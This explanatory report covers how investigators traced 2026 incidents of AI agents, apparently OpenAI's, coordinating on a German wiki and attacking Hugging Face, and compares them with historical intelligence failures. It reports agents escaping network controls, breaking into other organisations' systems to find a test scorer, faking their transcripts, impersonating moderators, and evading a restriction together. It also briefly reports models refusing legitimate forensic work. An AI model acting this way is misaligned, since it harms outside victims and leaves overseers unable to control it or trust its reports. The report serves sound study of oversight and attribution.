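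Telling agents from people was unusually easy here because DSEwiki had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. At that rate, its human users would have made about 0.2 edits in the six weeks when the agents were active, but the researchers found about 17,000. The same behaviour would be much harder to distinguish from other activity on a busy site.

The content helped to rule out an ordinary spam program. When pages began to disappear, an agent worked out the order of the deletions and made a backup page that would be deleted last, which a fixed script would not normally do. A group of people was also unlikely to have written thousands of posts a week about obscure statistics.

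### What happened between May and September

Most of these dates come from Von Arx and colleagues. Willison reports the moderator's first clean-up and the size of the June surge, and Stanciuc (2026) gives the date of the discovery in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | The agents make their first known attempt to edit a public wiki, PublicTestWiki |
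| 24 May | They post on DSEwiki for the first time, beginning with lists of links |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the posts and removes them as spam |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, with about 13,000 edits over the next week, and agents start to address each other directly |
| 19 June | An agent notices that pages are disappearing in alphabetical order and makes a backup with a name starting "ZZZ" |
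| 21 June | Addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The agents stop |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki |
| 1–2 July | The agents make a last few edits |
| Late August | The researchers find the posts |
| 4 September | They publish their report |

Willison says the test edits of 11 May were made on a different wiki, UseModWiki's own practice page. The table uses the researchers' account because they collected the data.

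The agents had to answer a series of timed questions, usually five, by searching the web. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, then a break of more than 43 minutes in which it could search but did not yet know the next question. Agents used the wiki to share answers and useful links so that others could finish in time. Some tried to predict the next questions.

A human moderator saw these traces on 2 June, nearly three months before the researchers did. In the terms used earlier, the moderator detected the activity but misjudged what it was. The mistake was reasonable, because almost every sudden run of links on an abandoned wiki is spam, and the agents had so far posted mainly links.

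By 19 June the mistake was less reasonable, because many posts were plainly messages from one AI agent to another. But whoever deleted the pages went through thousands of them in alphabetical order and probably didn't read them closely. The posts then stayed unchanged in the public edit history for two months before readers looking for agents arrived in late August.

### How many posts there were

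News reports gave several different totals, mostly because they counted different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 18,000 | All the agents' posts that the researchers found, on every site |
| About 17,000 | Those on DSEwiki |
| More than 15,000 | Edits on DSEwiki, as several news reports put it |
| About 13,000 | Edits in the week from 16 June |
| More than 3,700 | Names under which the agents posted |

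The figure of 17,000 is from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), which lists Uncyclopedia and Texteditors.org among the other sites. "More than 15,000" is consistent with it but less precise. The actual number was probably somewhat higher than these figures because the wikis did not save the shortest edits.

There were about five posts for each name. The number of names may differ from the number of agents, because one agent could use several names and several agents could share one.

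Reports also differ on how long the episode lasted. The agents were active on DSEwiki for just under six weeks, from 24 May to 2 July, with nearly all the activity in the first 30 days. The "two months" in some headlines is closer to the seven and a half weeks that began with the first test edit on another site.

### The evidence that the agents were OpenAI's

When the researchers published, OpenAI had not confirmed anything, and the evidence for its involvement was circumstantial. In *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*, Stan (2026) argues that the names and the cloud addresses were suggestive but not conclusive. That is right, although the visits to the wiki were better evidence than either.

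About half of the names referred to OpenAI, for example "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". A person could choose such a name to embarrass the company. A model can also be wrong about its own origin, especially if its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers. Names on this wiki were unreliable anyway, since some of the agents impersonated its moderators. The agents also read each other's posts and could copy the style, so thousands of names amount to far fewer independent pieces of evidence. Still, it is hard to see why another company's agents would pick OpenAI's name so often.

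About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft Azure, the cloud service that OpenAI has long used. But anyone can rent machines from Azure. If a quarter of the other possible operators also ran their agents there, this evidence would have a likelihood ratio of about 4 in favor of OpenAI. The ratio would be about the same for 100 edits as for 17,000, because an operator that uses Azure will normally use it for all its edits. The agents also used addresses at Amazon, at the hosting company DigitalOcean and on Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, so a smaller sample of edits could have pointed to the wrong company.

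The tasks were good evidence that someone was training or testing AI agents, and they suggested an AI developer. Few other organisations would give large numbers of agents the same timed questions, with breaks of fixed length, about subjects such as the wages of construction workers. But the tasks were poor evidence of who was responsible, because every large developer trains and tests agents on web searches, and an outside laboratory could have been testing OpenAI's models for its own purposes.

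*OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (Abdullahi, 2026) also mentions requests labelled ChatGPT-User, the name ChatGPT declares when it opens a page for someone. These requests add little evidence, because the label is easy to fake and a genuine request might only mean that somebody had asked ChatGPT about the wiki.

On 21 June, addresses on OpenAI's own network in San Francisco began opening pages on DSEwiki as a person would. The agents had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, but they stopped the next day. If each day independently had a 4 in 30 chance of passing without edits, the probability of the eight days without edits that followed would be about one in ten million.

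That calculation rules out an ordinary run of quiet days, but not a planned end, since the batch of tasks might have finished on 22 June, a day after someone at OpenAI happened to look. The visits could also have had an innocent cause, such as an employee who had heard that agents were using the company's name. But that employee could not have switched off another company's agents, so the visits and the stop together are much stronger evidence than either alone.

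A later discovery made it less likely that the wiki's moderators had caused the stop. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar agents on an unrelated website. Their traffic there collapsed on the same day, which a moderator of a German wiki could not have caused. Something had changed on the operator's side, whether somebody intervened or the tasks ran out.

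Invented numbers can illustrate how much each item might contribute. Suppose six developers were equally likely initially, making the odds for OpenAI 1 to 5. If the names were 10 times as likely with OpenAI's agents as with another developer's, the odds would become 2 to 1. If the use of Azure were 4 times as likely with OpenAI's agents, and the tasks equally likely either way, the odds would rise to 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If the visits followed by the stop were 20 times as likely, the odds would reach 160 to 1, or more than 99%. Smaller ratios would give a lower probability, but the visits would probably still raise it most.

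### OpenAI's response

On 4 September, an OpenAI spokesperson would not yet say who the agents belonged to or when the company had learned of them, according to TechCrunch's *Another swarm of OpenAI agents reached the open internet* (2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had not had a chance to review the findings before publication. A company still checking might well say the same, so the response was weak evidence about whether the agents were OpenAI's.

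Reuters published its own story that day. Two sources told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known of the incident for weeks and kept it quiet. Four sources described resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers, to a wider investigation. Willison quotes these passages and OpenAI's reply, which called claims that its legal team had discouraged investigation of the incident "false". He points out that this denial covers only what the lawyers did, not whether OpenAI knew of the incident.

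On 5 September OpenAI acknowledged what it now called the "wiki incident" and said it had not made the incident public. According to SiliconANGLE, the company explained that it had historically treated misalignment, or behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, "largely as a research question" to describe in research publications. It had handled the Hugging Face intrusion as a security incident and disclosed it, but had seen the wiki posts as another example of behaviour it had already documented. It promised a framework for reporting such cases and said it was still notifying others whom its models had affected in less significant ways.

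This confirmed that the researchers had been right about who ran the agents, but not when OpenAI knew about them. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, notes that the statement gave no date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues, based on the visits, that the company knew before its agents attacked Hugging Face on 9 July, and that it kept the wiki out of the outside review of that attack.

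The visits show that somebody on OpenAI's network had opened the wiki by 21 June, and the visits from 33 addresses on 26 June look like an internal inquiry. Those addresses accounted for 30% of the browsing that the researchers attributed to people at OpenAI. But nobody can tell a person's job from an address. An engineer may have found the posts and ended the run without any executive hearing of it until August, which would also fit what Reuters' sources said about "weeks".

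Regulators may have a better record. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when the report was sent. According to Nolan, the EU's AI Act gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. If OpenAI sent the report before September, it told a regulator while saying nothing to the public. No US law required disclosure. Pat Ryan, a member of Congress, said that he and a colleague had asked OpenAI about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that it had refused to answer.

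### How others extended the search

Within hours, other people began to find agents on more sites. They could now search for text from the published posts instead of guessing what kind of website to check. Volunteers searched for the agents' names and for phrases the agents reused, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

How much a match proves depends on how likely somebody else is to have written the same text. A page title such as "ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive" is so odd that a second copy is almost certainly connected to the first. A question about cancer statistics in Iowa is weaker evidence, since a student might ask it. On simple text-sharing sites, investigators found more than 100 messages in which agents worked together on such a question, and students are much less likely to have written those.

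Once the report came out on 4 September, anyone could copy the names as a joke, and news stories and archives repeated them. An investigator who finds one of the names therefore needs a reliable timestamp from before that date.

*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes several of the new finds. From May to July, agents edited a high-school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times to share links useful for their tasks. Vanderbilt University's public website statistics showed tens of thousands of requests for a single campus news page. The requests included the agents' queries for FBI crime data and one user's access key.

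The Vanderbilt log is a different kind of trace from a wiki message, because the agents were not obviously writing for anyone to read. Researchers should also check such material before republishing it. The log contained a real person's key, and posting the raw log would have spread the key further.

On 9 September Reuters brought several of these efforts together, drawing on six sets of independent investigators and on data it had reviewed itself. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Used At Least 10 More Sites For Unauthorized Communications* (2026) quotes Reuters's finding that the agents had used more than 10 previously undisclosed websites.

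Having six groups is good protection against one group's mistake about what a page contained. It is weaker evidence that every site involved OpenAI, because any group that searched for strings from the first report also took its attribution from that report. Comparing which sites each group found can also help estimate how many remain unfound.

The totals for additional sites also differ, as the totals for posts did. Reuters reported more than 10, Nolan at least 12 on the same day, and Axios at least 14 a day later. All three are minimums because the search was still going on, and they don't count exactly the same thing. Reuters counted sites that agents used to communicate, while Nolan's article also covers services from which they took data. DSEwiki is one of several wikis on a larger site, prowiki.org, which one person might count once and another several times. Axios adds that most of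 the new finds were small and unconfirmed, and that nobody had traced them to a company. The number of sites with well-established OpenAI activity was therefore lower than any of these totals.

### What later searches found

Cable and colleagues published the largest extension on 23 September, through the research organisation Transluce. They examined urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address for a user and keeps a public record of the result. They found about 30,000 scans from November 2025 to September 2026 that may have come from agents.

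The researchers are fairly confident about activity from 6 March, more than two months before the first test edit on a wiki. On that day, an agent tried to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics and changed its approach each time it failed. They are less sure about the simpler requests in November. Similar activity continued elsewhere until at least 16 September, even though the wiki posts ended in June.

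In May and June, agents also tried to break into three providers of public data. Cable and colleagues link two of the attempts, against Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, to the agents on the wiki because the targets, methods and timing matched. Any one of these matches could be a coincidence, since Data USA is a popular source of statistics, but they are more convincing together. The researchers did not directly link the third attempt, against a digital library at the University of New Mexico, to the wiki agents.

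Cable and colleagues saw no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but warned that urlquery.net also offers private scans, which they could not read. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. They thought these intrusions probably overlapped with what they had found. If so, the public record included some of the failed attempts but not the more serious activity.

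Website owners could search more of their sites than volunteers could. On 5 October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, published the results of a search of its own services. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the search found unpublished edits by OpenAI's agents, some of them potentially malicious, and failed attempts to misuse a public note-taking tool. An outsider searching Wikipedia's published pages would have missed the unpublished edits. Other agents, which Wikimedia thought were "likely" OpenAI's, had used the tool to take notes on their tasks but did not appear to coordinate with each other.

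### What the researchers could not see

Von Arx and colleagues could read only what the agents had posted. An agent usually writes out its reasoning, known as its chain of thought, before it acts, and OpenAI keeps that text. The researchers expected the chain of thought to contain much better evidence of the agents' motives and strategy.

An outsider who sees only the posts has to be careful with words such as "collude". The researchers define the term by behavior, as cooperating for an advantage in a way that the agents' developers had not intended. The posts are strong evidence that the agents did this, but much weaker evidence that an agent understood it was breaking a rule or cared about the others. Agents called themselves a "swarm" in three posts, according to the Ars Technica article *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, but three posts out of 18,000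 are weak evidence of how the agents saw themselves.

A post can also be wrong about what its author did. On 20 June one agent described a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later another wrote that the method had worked. Outsiders could establish that the second agent wrote this, but needed OpenAI's records to check whether it was true. The researchers were also unsure whether the tasks were part of the agents' training or a test of their abilities.

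That uncertainty affects the open question of how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Willison suggests training may have taught them. If an agent that used DSEwiki got better results, training would have reinforced its behaviour, and later versions might have used the wiki without having to discover it. Cable and colleagues think the growing sophistication of the scans from November to June is consistent with this kind of learning but does not prove it.

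A simpler explanation for part of this is that a capable model can think of this type of website from general knowledge. Kimi K3 named UseModWiki when the researchers asked, and it had presumably never worked on OpenAI's tasks. Agents that searched for such a site might then have come across posts by the agents that got there first. But this doesn't explain why the first agents chose DSEwiki out of all the old wikis on the internet. To answer that, someone would need to compare successive versions of the model and read what the earliest agents wrote before they posted.

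## Establishing whose agent it was and what it was doing

The researchers who found OpenAI's agents on a German wiki could make a good case that the company was responsible, but they couldn't tell whether anyone there had wanted the agents to post. When investigators identify a human burglar, they usually learn both who was responsible and who intended the act. An AI agent may run on one company's machine, under a second company's account, with a third company's model and on somebody else's instructions.

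### Six steps from a machine to a purpose

To attribute an agent's actions fully, an investigator has to answer six questions.

| Step | Evidence an outsider may have | Who holds the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Machine: which computer sent the requests? | IP addresses in server logs | The hosting company |
| Account: whose login or rental was it? | User names, access keys, wallet addresses | The hosting company and other services the agent used |
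| Operator: who was running the agent? | Files and computer names the agent left behind, the kind of task, an admission | The operator |
| Model: which AI model was it? | Declared names, style, behaviour | The operator, and the developer if it hosts the model |
| Instruction: what had someone told it to do? | Any part of the instruction that the agent repeats | The operator, and the developer if it hosts the model |
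| Purpose: what was it trying to achieve? | What it searched for, took and ignored | The operator, in the agent's recorded reasoning |

Investigators sometimes answer a later question before an earlier one. Zenity's decoy server, for example, recorded the instructions of a hacking agent that an unnamed intruder was running. The last question has two parts, what the operator wanted from the agent and what the agent was trying to do, because these may differ. In July 2026 they differed so much that one operator's agents broke into another company without the operator noticing.

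### The intrusion as Hugging Face saw it

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a combination of security alerts exposed the intrusion. The company, which runs a site for AI models and datasets, has a monitoring system that uses a language model to sort such alerts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the warning came late because the system hadn't ranked the signals from several security tools as serious enough or connected them in time. The agents entered the company's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and staff cut them off on Monday.

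Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes how staff retrieved logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base, matched them with the company's own logs, and recovered about 17,600 actions. About 4,900 of these date from 9 and 10 July, before the agents reached the production systems, so Hugging Face probably learned of most of those early actions only from the retrieved logs. It would have known much less if the agents had used a machine that kept no logs, or had erased its logs.

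Staff used AI to analyse the records in hours instead of days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work because it involved real attack code. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on their own computers.

On 16 July Hugging Face announced, on good evidence, that an autonomous agent system had carried out the intrusion. The reconstruction contains 7,677 actions from 11 July alone, or one every 11 seconds around the clock. A script can work that fast, but the intruder also changed its approach when something failed and returned to earlier leads. A human team might have done that, but is unlikely to have kept up that speed for days.

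The agents belonged to a developer that was testing its own models with reduced safeguards, and most of them used an unreleased model. The disclosure named no operator, and Hugging Face said it didn't know which model was involved. It suggested either a commercial model that someone had tricked into ignoring its safeguards or an open model without any. Both suggestions were reasonable but wrong, and an investigator who divided all the probability between them would have ruled out the correct answer.

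Hugging Face had some clues to the operator's identity. Its site blocked some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server. That was weak evidence, because OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and had ordinary reasons to connect. The name of an internal OpenAI computer also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation, although it is unclear whether staff had noticed it by 16 July. The name was a much better clue, but an intruder who had broken into OpenAI first could have left it too, and only OpenAI could rule that out.

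### How OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | The agents take the first action that Hugging Face later recovered |
| 11 July | They enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
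| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate agents inside its own network, but it sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare findings, and OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI identifies itself publicly |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts OpenAI's first contact on 16 July, based on a talk the company gave at a security conference. The different date doesn't affect the main point that OpenAI first approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

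A routine request revealed the connection. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face access keys in an outside storage account that the agents were using, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the keys. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. It had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's internal computer.

Together these matches are very strong evidence. An unrelated attacker might have found some of the same keys, because they had been exposed on the internet, but would be very unlikely to also use the same storage account or leave behind the name of a computer inside OpenAI.

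The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advised readers to treat OpenAI's first account with suspicion, since a company can use a story about a dangerously capable model as advertising. That is a sensible reason to question how OpenAI described the models' abilities, but a weaker reason to doubt who ran them, because the victim's records supported the same identification and Hugging Face accepted it.

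For about 11 days, OpenAI had the records of the attack without knowing it was responsible. It had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious activity to agents taking the same test, and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of an internal server. So an operator's silence, or even a sincere denial, is weak evidence that its agents weren't involved.

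### What investigators learned inside OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records over six days in July and August. Two came from METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. They reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another inside OpenAI's network. Between 8 and 13 July, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

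Several of Hugging Face's conclusions held up, namely that the attacker was autonomous, that its goal was related to the test, and that the attack peaked on 11 July. The agreement on the peak is useful because Hugging Face counted actions in the logs it had recovered, while Wijk and colleagues counted agents and messages in OpenAI's data.

Hundreds of agents shared tools and keys during the attack. But *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, where skybrian reposted the early version of Hugging Face's timeline, describes one agent that kept losing its temporary workspace, rebuilt its tools and carried on. From outside, a group that passes its work along can look like one very persistent individual. Hugging Face counted 17,600 actions, an average of only 25 for each of the 700 attackers. Many of them worked for days, so the count probably covers a small part of what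 they did.

The explanation of the agents' purpose also changed. In July, OpenAI (2026) said the models were seeking the test's solutions, and Hugging Face drew the same conclusion. The only customer content the agents had accessed was in five datasets that seemed connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. This was good evidence that the agents were seeking information about the test, but it couldn't show what information.

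According to the agents' reasoning, most were trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had impossible tasks, because roughly 30 to 40% of the ExploitGym programs can't be broken into in the required way. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they believed a scorer would read their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. No outsider could have inferred this motive from the stolen data, because the motive depended on a false belief.

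A language model classified the reasons 100 agents had for joining the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. It judged the scorer to be the main reason for about 60% of the agents and the solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these labels carefully, so the percentages aren't reliable, though the labels do show that the scorer mattered.

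In the records, many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." This casts doubt on Forlini's suggestion that the models might not even have considered their work cheating. A Hugging Face engineer did tell Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", since it had asked cloud services only to simulate every destructive command.

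An outsider could also have misread how the attack ended, by crediting Hugging Face's defences when its count fell by half on 12 July. OpenAI's records show that a large share of the agents stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 that day, and Wijk and colleagues think some process at OpenAI probably ended them. Hugging Face did lock out the remaining agents, but only after most of the activity was over.

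Some questions needed internal records from the start. About 95% of the attackers ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is sold to the public. They were instructed to use one particular flaw in a test program and told that other approaches would fail, so nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that executives and researchers were asking OpenAI for this kind of information in July, including how the model had justified its behaviour to itself.

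### The limits of the inquiry

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions to investigate. The scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well the safeguards worked and whether there had been similar incidents.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators had to paraphrase many of the more than 100 passages in their private version. It removed details of how the main model was trained and used. The investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they mark. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected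 some decisions about wording and redactions.

More data changed their findings considerably. At first OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, the records of individual agents' reasoning and commands. By the second visit they had about 285, which turned out to cover only about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit they received many more, for a total of about 1,300. They learned only then that agents had falsified some of the transcripts.

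To test whether the final set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and found the agents that had written 99 of them. This supports their estimate that the set includes the agents behind more than 95% of the messages, although with a sample of that size the true figure could be almost exactly 95%.

The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The investigators noticed no lies but could not rule them out.

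At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands or results that the agents had faked. Every case found was a small test, but a more skilful fake would be harder to find. Investigators can therefore also use external traces to check transcripts. If a transcript shows a harmless command while the victim's log shows an attack at the same moment, the transcript is wrong.

### When the evidence points to the wrong party

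A misleading name produced one false lead in this case. The outside machine that the agents used as a base was labelled CyberGym, the name of a well-known test of hacking ability, but the test's maintainers had nothing to do with it. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that on 30 July Hugging Face corrected its account to say that an unknown third party had set up the machine and chosen the label.

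The agents also had trouble identifying one another. Anyone could post on their message board under any name, and one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. On 13 July some began to sign their messages cryptographically. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name, but nothing showed who that was. At least one agent also trusted a signature without checking it.

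State hackers plant false evidence. In February 2018 a computer attack disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. The malicious program contained a hidden record of the software used to build it that matched earlier North Korean programs. The security company Kaspersky showed in *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* (2018) that the record was forged, because the program relied on newer software than the record listed. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

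Hackers can also use other hackers' equipment. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a group linked to Russia, had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers. A victim who traced such an attack would have found a real Iranian server and wrongly blamed the Iranian hackers.

Attribution can still succeed when investigators have many traces over a long period. Mandiant, another security company, followed one group for years and in *APT1* (2013) linked it to a Chinese military unit in Shanghai. The hackers used Shanghai IP addresses and computers set to simplified Chinese in 97% of 1,905 connections. Any one of these details is easy to fake, but faking them consistently for years is much harder. The United States charged five officers of the unit in 2014.

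An agent's brief visit gives investigators far fewer chances to catch a slip. An impostor can also easily imitate another agent's name, writing style and choice of cloud company, as in the wiki case.

An investigator should therefore ask what an impostor would have had to do to leave each trace. Anyone can write "OpenAI" in a user name, but knowing the name of a computer inside OpenAI's network requires access or a leak. It also helps to look for details that nobody had a reason to fake, such as the outdated software list in the Olympic program. A mistake can have serious consequences. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the same intrusion by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

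### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in *Visibility into AI Agents* and *IDs for AI Systems*, both from 2024. Each running copy of an agent would carry an identifier. Websites and other agents could use it to look up details such as the system behind the agent, the company that deployed it and where to report a problem. The signed web requests already in use mainly identify the provider. An identifier for each copy could also distinguish one misbehaving agent from thousands of others at the same company.

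This would work best for agents whose operators want others to recognise them. It probably would not have identified the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because they had escaped the network controls where an identifier would most naturally be attached, and they were using other people's accounts and machines. An identifier tied to one of those accounts would have pointed to another victim.

Websites could refuse important actions to any agent without an identifier, which would make evasion harder. But they would first have to recognise that a visitor was an agent, and an intruder could steal a valid identifier as easily as an access key. Identifiers also create a privacy risk if a website can use them to track everything a person's agent does.

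Internal records linked to each agent would have been more useful in July. If OpenAI had been able on 17 July to search its agents' outgoing connections for Hugging Face's address, it might have identified itself as the agent's operator three days earlier. Such a search doesn't need the agent's cooperation, provided the agent can't alter the records.

### Duties to report incidents

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

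1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

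The Hugging Face intrusion caused no known injuries or damage on that scale, so only the fourth kind could apply, and a lawyer could argue either side of whether it does. The agents did get around OpenAI's controls, and ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking, not escape or deception. The law also lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight as a possible source of catastrophic risk. But breaking through a barrier isn't necessarily deception, and the agents faked their transcripts to fool a scorer that did not exist. If the duty to report applied and began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to meet it. OpenAI had told the public by 21 July.

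The wiki posts fit the definition less well. The agents evaded a restriction, but nobody was hurt, and messages about timed questions are poor evidence of a catastrophic risk. The intrusions into Australian government websites would also have to meet the fourth test unless they caused injury or enormous damage.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it covers none of these cases. It gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident, but its final definition of an incident closely follows California's, so the same doubts would arise. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader and included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face intrusion would have fitted that wording much better.

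Even a broader definition would not have helped identify the attacker sooner, because the deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI didn't make the connection until 20 July. A reporting duty is more useful when a company knows what its agents did and keeps quiet, as OpenAI did for a time about the wiki. But both laws send reports to a state office instead of the victim, and California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a website owner could still be looking for the operator after it had reported the incident.

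## Misses, false alarms and concealment: how to judge a finding

OpenAI at first failed to recognise evidence in its own records that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Intelligence services have also overlooked evidence in their own files, and at other times have reported weapons that did not exist. Three of these failures are useful to study because officials with access to the secret files later compared what analysts had believed with what was true.

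### Iraq's calutrons

In the 1980s Iraq secretly built plants to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate the kind of uranium needed for a bomb. The United States had used calutrons during the Second World War and then replaced them with cheaper methods. Western analysts knew Iraq was trying to buy parts for gas centrifuges, a more modern technology. Few looked for calutrons, because they didn't expect anyone to choose a method the Americans had given up.

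When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two Iraqi nuclear sites. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, an official review published in 1993, reported that United Nations inspectors had since found more than 20, so the planners had known of at most a tenth of them. The evidence was hard to interpret even on the ground. Inspectors toured Tarmiya, the main calutron plant, in May 1991, but could not tell what it was for until specialists who knew the American calutrons of the Second World War recognised the equipment in the inspectors' photographs.

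### The weapons that Iraq did not have

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, search teams found no stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme.

Much of the nuclear case against Iraq depended on its attempts to buy up to 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while experts at the US Department of Energy thought artillery rockets more likely. Iraq already made a rocket from tubes of the same alloy and diameter, so it would probably have wanted more of them whether or not it was enriching uranium. The likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1. CIA analysts also pointed to the secrecy of the purchase, but sanctions stopped Iraq from openly importing such tubes for any military purpose, so it would have hidden purchases for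 rockets too.

Almost all the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. American military intelligence circulated nearly 100 reports based on his statements. An analyst who treated 100 such reports as independent, and gave each a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, would have multiplied the odds that the laboratories existed by almost 14,000.

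A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. The Senate Intelligence Committee had found a year earlier that analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. In Britain, Lord Butler's review found that some assessments reflected an overreaction to earlier errors. Analysts had missed a real programme before 1991 and were anxious not to miss another. Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces misses but produces more false alarms, and reducing both requires better evidence.

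### India's test in May 1998

In December 1995 American satellites photographed preparations at Pokhran, India's nuclear test site. The US ambassador showed Indian officials the evidence, and India did not test. On 11 May 1998 India exploded three devices at the same site, and the US government learned of the tests from the Indian government's announcement.

This time India had prepared the test with the satellites in mind. Even so, American newspapers reported that images taken a few hours before the explosions showed signs of preparation, and that no analyst had examined them in time. The party that had just won the election had also given public warning by campaigning on making India an openly nuclear power.

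Admiral David Jeremiah, who led the official review, said that intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed the new Indian government would behave as Americans would. He also found that there were too few people to examine the available images, and recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge analysts' assumptions.

### Absent traces and misunderstood traces

Two days later India announced two more, much smaller explosions. Seismic stations abroad had clearly recorded the first tests but detected no signal from the later ones. Either the explosions were weaker than India said or the ground had muffled them. Closer study of the recordings could not have recovered a signal that never reached the instruments. The failure with the satellite images of 11 May was of a different kind, because the images contained the trace but nobody understood it in time.

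The difference matters when deciding what to improve. The chance of detecting an activity is a product of several chances:

$$p = P(\text{recorded}) \times P(\text{examined} \mid \text{recorded}) \times P(\text{understood} \mid \text{examined})$$

In a hypothetical example, sensors record 90% of cases, analysts examine 20% of the recordings, and they understand half of what they examine. The chance of detection is then 9%. Perfect sensors would raise it only to 10%, while examining twice as many recordings would raise it to 18%.

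### The false tip in Philadelphia

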